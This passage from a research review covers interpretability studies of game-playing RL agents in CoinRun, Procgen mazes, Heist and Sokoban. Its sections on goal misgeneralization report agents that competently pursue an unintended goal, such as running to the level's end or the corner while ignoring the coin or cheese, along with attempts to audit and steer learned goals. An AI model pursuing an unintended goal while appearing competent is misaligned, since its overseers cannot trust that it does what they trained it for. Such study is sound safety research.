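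| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% (4–53) |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67.3% | 13% (6–23) |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% (10–21) |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% (24–45) |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% (54–90) |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 85% (75–90) |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% (70–96) |

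The share of interpretable features rose most between 1,000 and 30,000 training levels, roughly where the agents became good at new levels. Scores on the training levels were nearly constant and did not reflect this change. When the network was trained on 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly throughout a level, which suggested that it had memorized how many steps remained. Its features focused on background objects that don't affect the game.

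The team considered the hypothesis "highly unproven" and listed several weaknesses in the evidence. The ratings were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 53% of the features interpretable and the other 9%. The raters didn't know how many levels each network had trained on, but could partly guess from the smoothness of the value curve. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which can bias the result.

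Generalization and interpretability improved together as the number of training levels increased, so the experiment can't show whether diversity makes features interpretable by forcing them to generalize, as hypothesized. It also varied only the number of levels, so it doesn't show what would happen with more varied graphics or rules.

### Why generated images failed

The patches used to label the features came from real frames. A common alternative, gradient-based *feature visualization*, starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to strengthen the response of a chosen unit. The method works well for networks that classify photographs. If a unit detects dogs, for example, the resulting image may contain recognizable parts of dogs.

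For the CoinRun network, it produced only featureless clouds of colour, except in the first layer. The team tried shifting, rotating and rescaling the image during the process, discouraging extreme colours, and targeting a different kind of response. They also retrained the network with randomly generated graphics and noise added to the images, and briefly tried adversarial training, which exposes a network to images designed to fool it. None of this noticeably improved the pictures.

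Their explanation was that CoinRun requires little visual skill. A network can recognize a coin or a buzzsaw from a small arrangement of pixels, because the game draws only a few kinds of object. This shortcut works on real frames, but training doesn't determine how the network should respond to images the game can't draw. The generating process searches among all possible images, so it finds meaningless ones that happen to produce a strong response.

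This only partly supports the diversity hypothesis. The uniform graphics made features hard to visualize even in the layer where the team could identify objects by other means, so a lack of variety at one level may affect the others. Random graphics also didn't help, though under the hypothesis one might expect them to. The team suggested that diversity may need to be judged by what the task requires. If an agent can solve the game with simple visual tricks, more varied graphics may not force it to learn anything better.

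Image patches from real play avoid meaningless pictures. But they can't show whether a channel responds to the coin, the wall or the combination if coins always appear next to walls in the patches.

### Networks that predict the coin's reward

The closest later work on the hypothesis examined reward predictors instead of policies. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained convolutional networks to predict the reward from two consecutive CoinRun frames. The reward was 10 if the player reached the coin and 0 otherwise. The dataset contained about a million frame pairs from 9,925 attempts. On pairs it hadn't trained on, one of the networks had an average squared error of 0.046, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the mean reward.

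Images generated to maximize the predicted reward again looked meaningless, with blotches that changed from pink to cyan between the two frames. The network predicted rewards between 200 and 1,200 for them. Even random noise received average predictions between 7 and 71, depending on the network and on whether both frames contained the same noise.

Filan also edited real frames by hand. In 16 examples in which the player reached the coin, both networks predicted an average reward of 9.7. Moving the player and coin to the left of the image lowered the averages to 6.0 and 7.6. Placing the coin above the player, so that the player jumped up to it, lowered them to 0.15 and 0.3. A linear formula couldn't accurately recover the distance between player and coin from the networks' internal responses. The networks evidently responded to the usual appearance of a successful ending, not to contact between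 the player and a coin in general.

These results count against a simple version of the diversity hypothesis, because randomly generated levels didn't produce the hoped-for features. But they don't test it directly, because Filan didn't vary the number of levels, and the networks learned from correct answers instead of choosing actions. The 9,925 attempts also cover at most 9,925 levels, and at around that number of levels the OpenAI team's ratings averaged only 68%.

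### Moving the coin

In all these training levels, the coin was at the right end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested what agents would do if it were somewhere else. They trained agents with PPO and the Impala encoder on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version, with the coin always at the end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin was at a random reachable place, but the graphics, obstacles and controls stayed the same.

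The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new setting. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a *capability failure*, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible, as happened to most of the Pong agents that faced the lazy opponent.

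The reward for collecting the coin was correct, but in training it didn't distinguish between two goals:

| | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that heads for the coin | rewarded | rewarded |
| Agent that runs to the end | rewarded | rewarded only if it hits the coin on the way |

Training included only the first column. Goal misgeneralization therefore differs from *misspecification*, in which the designer rewards the wrong thing. In Kangaroo, for example, punching monkeys earned more than reaching the baby. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to illustrate this distinction and notes that a system can have both problems.

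Running right solved every training level, so one could argue that the agent made no mistake. Langosco and colleagues accept that the training data left the goal ambiguous. In their view, which solution the agent learns then depends on the network and the training method, and running right may be easier to learn than locating a coin.

The problem became much smaller when the training data ruled out the simpler goal. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin, and larger shares helped more. The original training levels had been highly diverse, but not in the coin's position.

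Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent also ran to the end of the level and typically ignored a coin in the middle. When they varied the coin's position during training, but only within the last 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere, perhaps because the variation made running right unreliable while keeping the coin easy to find.

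### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores coins will still collect some, because a player running through a level often hits one by chance. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report that their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins. A simple program that randomly alternated between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%.

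With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the agent sought the coin. A trained agent avoids lava and enemies better than a random program, so it gets further and passes more coins. In one recorded level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind it.

Other comparisons used an invisible coin to control for such differences in skill. Shah and colleagues found that their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their trained agents missed it less often than that. The coin may therefore have weakly influenced some agents, but all three research teams concluded that it wasn't the main influence.

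Armstrong and colleagues made this comparison to test ACE, a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. ACE recorded images from 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin, both of which fitted the original training data. A person could pick the correct goal by comparing two images. The agent then trained towards that goal for another 100,000 steps and collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, without asking a person, collected it in 65.42%. The evidence comes from only one game, and because the algorithm is secret, other researchers can't examine how it produced the two candidates.

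### A coin detector without a search for coins

The researchers who moved the coin also tested the network that the OpenAI team had analysed. With the coin moved, this network too ran to the end of the level and collected the coin only by accident, even though it had a channel that responded to coins and the coin raised its value estimate in ordinary levels.

A possible reason is that the coin was useful for predicting success but not for choosing a direction. When a coin came into view in training, the end of the level was near, so the value estimate should rise. Moving right was best whether or not a coin was in view. The network could therefore develop a coin detector for its value estimate while its action output relied on a simpler rule.

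The two groups used different versions of CoinRun, which complicates the comparison. The OpenAI network was trained with speed squares in the corner, but the levels with moved coins came from the Procgen version, which has no speed squares. Their absence may have affected how the network responded to coins, although it still navigated the levels well. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained on the Procgen version behaved the same way, so the missing squares can't be the whole explanation.

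When the researchers applied the OpenAI team's tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer raised the value estimate. Several patterns included coins among their strongest examples, but none seemed to detect them independently of their surroundings. This would fit the false alarm in which a yellow-brown shape resembled a coin because it was next to a wall. But the researchers had extracted a new set of patterns from the altered levels, so the original coin channel may still have been active but not selected.

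Langosco and colleagues compared their agents' value estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. In gradient maps, the wall at the end stood out at least as much as the coin. The coin was sometimes highlighted too, so the maps alone weren't enough to tell whether it mattered.

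They then made the end wall passable to find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. The value estimate was highest when the player stood just to the left of the wall, so an agent guided by that estimate should have stayed there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it continued through. The action output and the value estimate had learned different substitutes for the coin, although they shared convolutional layers.

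PPO uses the value estimate during training but not to choose actions in play, so the value and action outputs need not agree in a new situation. An explanation of the value estimate, such as most of the OpenAI team's overlays, may therefore be accurate without explaining the agent's behaviour. To find out whether a policy pursues coins, an auditor also needs to examine the action output and, most importantly, test the agent where moving towards the coin and moving right require different actions.

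### Defining and predicting a learned goal

Saying that an agent's goal is to reach the end is an interpretation of its behaviour. To make this more precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a recorded path. In the "agent" explanation, the path comes from something trying to reach one of many possible goals. In the "device" explanation, it comes from a fixed rule for reacting to what is directly ahead. They call a failure goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and the path is more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

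In a 20 by 20 grid, they constructed paths that always led to the goal's old position after the goal moved. The negative logarithm of the probability, which is smaller for more probable paths, was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. The agent explanation therefore made the paths about eight million times more probable (e¹⁵·⁹). For paths that wandered randomly after the starting position changed, the values were 72 and 69, which slightly favoured the device explanation. The calculation requires a list of all possible goals, so it isn't practical for a game like CoinRun.

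Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that isn't restricted to reinforcement learning. It also requires the system to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally count a system as capable if it could quickly learn to achieve that goal. Neither definition requires the network to represent its goal internally.

Policies with named inputs can misgeneralize in the same way. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision tree trained in a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved this task, but a person reading its rules could see, without testing it with the goal moved, that it hadn't learned to look for the goal. The remedy, as in CoinRun, was to vary the training levels. Training with random positions for the goal and lava produced a tree that solved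 the varied task and was still readable.

Some researchers are trying to predict a pixel-based policy's learned goal from its training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 convolutional agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Brown and Young tested the agents in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 attempts per pair.

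They then gave every object a score for each agent and modelled its choices as

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A's score is higher by 1, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the rest. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although training had never required them to choose between two goals.

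The preferences also depended on the order of training. After training on the second object, the agent was still attracted to features of the first, even if the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued it more and learned less about the second object's new features. An auditor who knows only the last training task could therefore miss a goal left over from an earlier one.

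Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, but a maze agent in the study by Langosco and colleagues usually followed colour when the two conflicted. The visual feature a policy adopts as its goal may therefore depend on the objects and training setup, so a result from one game can suggest what to test in another but may not hold there.

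## Mazes: finding and moving the target inside the network

Langosco and colleagues, who moved the coin in CoinRun, also trained 15 networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes fetches it and sometimes runs to the corner, which is another case of goal misgeneralization. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) searched one of these networks for the numbers that represent the target. They found some, and could often send the mouse somewhere else by changing a single number.

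### The network and its mazes

The mazes come from the Procgen benchmark and measure up to 25 by 25 squares. They have no loops, so exactly one shortest path connects any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the attempt. The network receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, so a maze square is about 2.5 pixels wide. It can move the mouse in one of four directions or keep it still, and it has no memory.

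Each of the 15 networks is a wide version of the Impala design, with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, and was trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. The networks differ in where the cheese could be during training, from only the top right corner square to anywhere in the 15 by 15 region at the top right. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network trained with a 5 by 5 region.

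If the cheese is always in the corner square, running to the corner earns every reward, just as running right did in CoinRun. If the cheese can be anywhere in a 5 by 5 region, the mouse still has to find it after reaching the region. Turner (2023), who supervised the project, compared the networks in a follow-up post, *Maze-solving agents*. The network trained with the cheese in the corner square never went out of its way for cheese, and the one trained with a 2 by 2 region rarely did. Those trained with larger regions did so more readily.

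### Cheese or corner

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse's route doesn't show which of the two it is heading for. Mini and colleagues therefore looked for mazes with a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. From 10,000 random mazes, they dropped those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the training region, leaving 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

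They then tried to predict whether the mouse would fetch the cheese using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Three distances were useful, and the mouse was less likely to fetch the cheese when any of them was larger: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese.

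| Distances used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The distance between the cheese and the corner matters most. In one maze from the team's earlier blog post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), the mouse detours four squares to pick up cheese near the corner. In another, it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner.

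Mini and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese. Discounted reward depends only on the number of steps, so a distance that ignores walls shouldn't matter. Since including it improved the predictions, they concluded that the sight of nearby cheese triggers the network to pursue it. The evidence is thin. The two distances from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886, and leaving out the straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. When the team repeated the analysis on 13 of the networks, the straight-line distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one, while the other two distances had the expected effect in all 13.

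In some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner and settles in a dead end on the right-hand side. The team first dismissed these cases as exceptions but later decided that the network's goals were more complex than just cheese and corner. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) also describes a maze network that consistently moved to the top right, even when there was no explicit goal.

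### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the first residual unit of the second Impala block outputs 128 channels of 16 by 16 positions, or 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues displayed these channels while they moved the cheese around a maze. In channel 55, a patch of positive numbers followed the cheese, and the rest of the channel was mostly negative. They identified by eye eleven channels that tracked the cheese this way.

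A channel that tracks the cheese might not affect the mouse's choices, as with the coin detector in CoinRun. To check this, the team swapped responses between mazes:

1. Take maze A and a second maze B with different walls.
2. Run the network on maze B and record the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on maze A, but overwrite the eleven channels with the recording from B.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation, and compare the action with the usual one for maze A.

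If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If it is in different places, the mouse should act as though the cheese had moved.

In 200 mazes, replacing the channels with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese. If they affected it only through position, the second figure would be close to zero.

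A finer measurement gave a weaker result. The team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes and repeated the swap with eleven randomly chosen other channels:

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, only the cheese channels had more effect when the cheese position differed. But swapping them changed behaviour more than swapping the other channels did, even when the positions matched. The team suspected that it had picked channels with an unusually large influence on the action. The average also includes many corridor squares where only one move makes sense, which can hide large changes at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

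### Steering with one number

The team then set one of channel 55's 256 numbers to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 numbers in the layer unchanged. In many mazes, the mouse ignored the real cheese and went to the place that corresponded to the edited position. Redirecting a network's behaviour by changing its internal responses, without retraining it, is called *activation steering*.

Cheese normally produces values around 0.6 in this channel, so the edit is about nine times the usual strength. The team chose 5.5 by trying different values on one maze.

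To measure how well steering works, Mini and colleagues took the shortest path from the start to a target square and calculated

path score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where each p is the probability that the mouse takes the correct next step. For example, a path of three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a product of 0.36 and a score of 0.71. Taking the nth root makes short and long paths comparable.

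The researchers removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55, and 0.695 when they set one number in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. These scores aren't success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk a ten-step path without a pause or wrong turn 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time at 0.695. A mouse that hesitates or turns back can still reach the target, so the true success rate is higher than these percentages.

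The closest thing to a success rate is a team member's offhand estimate in the discussion below the blog post. By that estimate, with about eleven edited numbers, steering to the top left would work about half the time and steering to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

Steering fails most often when the target is far from the path between the start and the top right corner. The mouse then tends to head for the corner as usual. The edit raised the path score at every distance from that path, but the score started lower for distant targets. The effect of maze size is less clear. Turner's impression from individual mazes was that small ones were harder to steer in, but the paper's measurements show steering becoming less effective as mazes get larger.

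Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways to detect cheese. Similarly, the CoinRun network could still avoid many buzzsaws after the OpenAI team removed its buzzsaw pattern.

### Subtracting the cheese

The team had found channel 55 with the help of a cruder edit. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and subtracted one set of responses from the other:

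cheese vector = responses with cheese − responses without cheese

If a layer output only two numbers, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector would be (1, 1). In the real network, the vector has 32,768 entries. The team computed it once per maze, with the mouse at the start, and subtracted it from the layer's responses at every later position.

At the starting square, the subtraction recreates the responses to a maze without cheese. Elsewhere this isn't guaranteed, because the mouse's position has changed, but the subtraction still worked. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the effect isn't just due to disturbing the network.

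Subtracting the vector seems to make the later layers respond as if there were no cheese at a particular location. It probably doesn't reduce a general attraction to cheese, because adding the vector didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. In several mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse behave exactly as it did when the team removed the cheese from the picture. In at least one maze it didn't, so this account is incomplete.

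Turner built a second vector from the difference between the network's responses to a maze and to a version with an extra corridor leading to the extreme top right. Adding this "top-right vector" drew the mouse to that corner, including in mazes where it would otherwise have stopped in a dead end. Subtracting it had almost no effect, which Turner couldn't explain. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. At 10 or 20 times the normal strength, the top-right vector began to disrupt the mouse's navigation.

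Turner suspected that the same arithmetic would work in language models, and he and others later showed that it does.

### A goal or a belief?

The team's blog post described the cheese channels as part of the mouse's "motivation". A reader asked why they weren't simply a belief about where the cheese is. A belief here is an internal record of a fact about the maze, while a goal is whatever makes the policy head for one thing rather than another. The difference matters to an auditor because editing a belief only gives the policy false information about the maze and leaves its goal unchanged.

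Most of the evidence fits the belief reading. The channels depend mainly on where the cheese is, and the cheese vector works only at a particular location. Channel 55 also follows the cheese around the maze, whereas the mouse's readiness to fetch the cheese depends strongly on how close the cheese is to the corner. Some other part of the network therefore seems to decide between cheese and corner. The blog post describes the channels as passing on messages about the cheese's location, and acknowledges no in-depth understanding of how later layers use them.

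Turner replied that any motivation must consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation when examined one at a time. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the part of the network that draws the mouse to a place that changes with the cheese's position. By that definition, a channel that marks the place is part of the motivation. The team also pointed out that editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. They inferred that each channel triggers cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

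Turner agreed with the reader's main worry, which was that editing beliefs wouldn't be a reliable way to control a more capable agent. A false belief could have all sorts of consequences in an agent that makes complicated plans.

Experiments on this network can't settle the question, because it was always trained to approach the cheese. A network trained on two tasks could be used to settle it, with the colour of the maze's border indicating whether reaching the cheese earns a reward or a penalty. A channel that marks the cheese under both colours records a belief about where it is, while one that marks it only when the mouse should fetch it comes closer to a goal. A second test would edit the channels thought to encode the goal, then check whether the cheese's true position can still be recovered from other channels. If it can, but the mouse goes elsewhere, the edit has changed more than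 the network's belief about where the cheese is.

One attempt to find goals directly was mostly unsuccessful. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* studies an agent for Craftax, a survival game with many subtasks, such as gathering coal and hunting cows. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters that receives a symbolic description of the game instead of pixels. The researcher trained *linear probes*, the kind of formula that recovered the simulated cheetah's joint positions from its encoder, to identify the agent's current goal. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the raw input, because the situation usually makes it obvious what to do next. The probes therefore gave no evidence that the agent represents its goal separately, and attempts to steer the agent with them failed.

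Transplanting weights worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on single tasks, then transferred the weights that had changed to the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights were enough to make the original perform a task as well as the retrained copy. But each task needed its own set of weights, and the researcher interpreted them as reflexes tied to particular situations, not as a general goal that could be redirected to something new. The agent's named inputs didn't make its goals any easier to find.

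### Four targets in the same channels

A game with several targets is better for separating a target's location from the agent's choice of target, because the agent has to decide which one to go for. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarizes a University of Cape Town master's thesis on such a game, Procgen's Heist. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the matching locks and reach a gem. The network has only five convolutional layers, like the one in the OpenAI team's CoinRun study, and was trained with PPO for about 800 million steps on unlimited levels.

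In the first experiment, the researchers placed a single object at the end of a T-shaped maze. At every step of the agent's walk, they swapped in each of the three keys and the gem and recorded the average response of every channel. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different levels, whereas a network with a separate channel for each object should have activated different ones. The responses to the four objects rose and fell together during the walk, with average correlations of 0.956 in the third layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

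For the next experiment, the researchers put the four objects in the four arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. They then added one constant to every number in a layer:

| Layer | Constant added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | none | blue key, 93% |
| Fourth | +4.8 | green key, 94% |
| Fourth | −5.8 | red key, 52% |
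| Second | +0.30 | red key, 75% |
| Second | +0.40 | gem, 12% |

In the first layer, the best constant sent the agent to the gem 50% of the time. The agent could still navigate under most of these edits, but it more often collected nothing when the constants were large.

Adding the same amount everywhere doesn't single out any location, so this result is harder to explain as a false belief about location than the edit to channel 55. But if the level of a response indicates which object is present, the constant might make a green key register as a blue one, so the result doesn't prove that the constant changes a goal. It is also hard to predict which constant leads to which key. The red key required a negative constant in the fourth layer and a positive one in the second.

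### Clearing parts of the map

The researchers found a possible explanation by following individual channels through whole episodes. In the fourth layer, strongly negative responses covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected a key, the responses around the key's location rose to nearly zero. The average response of channel 18 rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end.

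Adding a positive constant makes the responses resemble those of a later stage, when the agent has already collected the blue key and should look for the green one. This fits the switch to green but doesn't explain why a negative constant leads to the red key. The Cape Town team could only speculate about the reason.

To test whether the negative regions guide the agent, the team *clamped* parts of the fourth layer, holding the responses there at a fixed value of zero. They clamped three of the four arms of the cross-shaped maze. The paths stayed open, but the agent went to the unclamped arm in every trial. It still avoided the clamped regions when the team shuffled the objects between the arms. Clamping 13 of the 32 channels was enough for this result, but leaving out one of the 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

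Zero is within the normal range of these channels, so this evidence is stronger than the evidence from adding constants. It shows that the responses in a region determine whether the agent goes there. It doesn't resolve the dispute about goals and beliefs, because clamping a region may either remove a mark that means "go here" or erase the key from the network's map, as subtracting the cheese vector seems to do.

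### What the probes found in each layer

The team also trained linear probes on every layer to predict the agent's current target and the direction of its next move. The last three layers are fully connected.

| Layer | Current target | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Convolution 2 | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Convolution 3 | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Convolution 4 | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| Fully connected 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
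| Fully connected 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Fully connected 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

They concluded that the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers turn it into a movement. The first claim is clearer than the second, since direction was already 63.6% predictable in the third convolutional layer and never rose above 67.3%.

Even the high probe accuracies for the target need a baseline. The keys come in a fixed order, so the keys left on the screen determine the current target. A probe could reach 99.3% by detecting those keys, even if the network has no separate representation of its target. The Craftax study checked for this by also running probes on the raw input.

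The low figure for the first layer is also misleading, because a probe can fail even when the information is present. In that layer, five individual channels detected the blue key, five the red key and three the gem, each with over 90% accuracy. The probe on the whole layer had access to all these channels and still scored 20.0%.

### Could the channels be mixtures?

The Heist network might still have a separate signal for each key, spread over the shared channels. A network can represent more quantities than it has channels by spreading each quantity over several of them. Each channel then contains a mixture, as *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains for the layers of robot policies, so the signal for one key wouldn't be visible in any single channel.

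A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for separating such mixtures. It is a small network that re-describes a layer's responses with a longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which should be zero. Its training reduces

loss = (original responses − rebuilt responses)² + λ × sum of the latents

where λ sets how strongly the method favours short descriptions. Suppose a layer has two channels, and the blue key produces (1, 0), the green key (0, 1) and the red key (0.7, 0.7). The autoencoder could describe the red key's responses as 0.7 of blue plus 0.7 of green, which adds up to 1.4. A separate latent for red gives the same responses with a single 1, so training favours the separate latent.

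The Cape Town team trained five autoencoders on each of the last two convolutional layers, with four times as many latents as channels. When the team replaced the original responses with the rebuilt ones, the agent performed at 102% of its original score for the third layer and 99.6% for the fourth. But the latents didn't specialize. Setting a single latent to different values at one place in the maze could send the agent to different objects, just as with the original channels. The team concluded that the network uses shared channels and distinguishes the objects by activation level.

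The check supports this conclusion but can't confirm it. A sparsity penalty that is too weak also gives near-perfect reconstruction, because it lets the latents copy the channels. Most of the edits that redirected the agent also used values above the 99.9th percentile of normal responses, which the team treats as a caveat. Sparse autoencoders don't always separate the things a policy represents, and *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cautions against assuming that they do in robot policies. In *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie applied the method to a small deep Q-network that plays a game with ghosts and power-ups. Some latents matched recognizable game situations and pushed the agent in sensible directions, but many were "dead" (never became active).

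### Auditing without knowing the storage format

The maze network has channels for its one target, while the key-collecting network marks four targets in shared channels. The Cape Town team suggests that networks with several goals may store them differently from networks with one. But the two networks also differ in depth, width and training levels, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of goals. Training the same design on both games would be a fairer test. The key-collecting results also come from one small network, mostly at a single point in its training. The overall pattern persisted at other points, but the roles of individual channels drifted.

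The Heist network keeps track of the green key without having a "green key channel", so failing to find one kind of representation is weak evidence that a network doesn't track something. Successful edits are more informative, particularly if the edited numbers stay within their normal range, but as with the buzzsaws in CoinRun, they don't show that those numbers are the only ones that matter.

Some tests don't depend on how the network stores its target. The decision squares revealed the pull towards the corner, and the maze without locks revealed the 93% preference for the blue key, before anyone had interpreted a channel. Both tests require the auditor to guess which targets might compete and to build situations that separate them. Looking inside the network can help the auditor guess, but they would have to do this again for each new network, and possibly after each further round of training.

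## Sokoban: a plan read from the channels

The maze studies located numbers that mark a target, but they didn't explain how a network computes a route. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, researchers have read a network's planned route from its channels, often dozens of moves ahead, and traced much of the calculation that produces it.

### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled board and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares. The player earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for completing the level. There is a penalty of 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small penalty for every move.

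Planning programs usually contain a model of the game and a search procedure that tries out moves in it. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network that has neither, called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A ConvLSTM is an LSTM (the memory layer from the first section) that stores its numbers in channels and updates them with convolutions.

The standard version has three ConvLSTM layers with 32 channels each. Their filters move one square at a time over a padded grid, so every channel keeps the layout of the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times. One such run is a *tick*:

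new state = f(f(f(old state, board), board), board)

Each layer receives the encoded board, its own previous state and the output of the layer below. For the bottom layer, that last input is the top layer's output from the previous tick. The network performs nine layer updates per move, then flattens the grid and chooses an action. The state carries over to the next move.

After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels. A deep residual network solved 96%, and I2A, which simulates future moves with a learned model, solved 84%. A network with ordinary LSTM layers, which don't preserve the grid, solved 74%.

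Two research groups later trained their own copies to study their internals. The network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) takes a symbolic board with seven yes-or-no entries per square, so it isn't strictly a pixel-based policy. The network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) takes a tiny colour image with one pixel per square. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then analysed the weights of that second network.

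### Asking about one square at a time

Bush and colleagues used linear probes, as in the maze studies, but to make predictions about individual squares. One probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off a given square, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe's possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never.

"Never" is correct for most squares, so a probe that always gave this answer would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, calculated separately for each answer:

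F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "left", precision is the share of "left" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true "left" squares that the probe finds. The table gives the average over the five answers for probes on the second layer and on the raw board.

| Probe reads | Box pushes: network | Box pushes: raw board | Agent's steps: network | Agent's steps: raw board |
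|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 93.5% | 25.4% | 85.6% | 22.6% |
| 3 by 3 squares | 94.7% | 52.3% | 88.9% | 46.2% |

The raw-board scores show that the answers are not simply visible in the input. The probes for the key-collecting network lacked this check. Reading the neighbouring squares as well helped the network probes very little, so the network stores its prediction for a square mostly at that square's own position.

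Probes trained to predict the agent's action a fixed number of moves ahead did only slightly better on the network's activations than on the raw board. The network apparently stores its plan by location ("push the box on this square left") rather than as a numbered list of moves.

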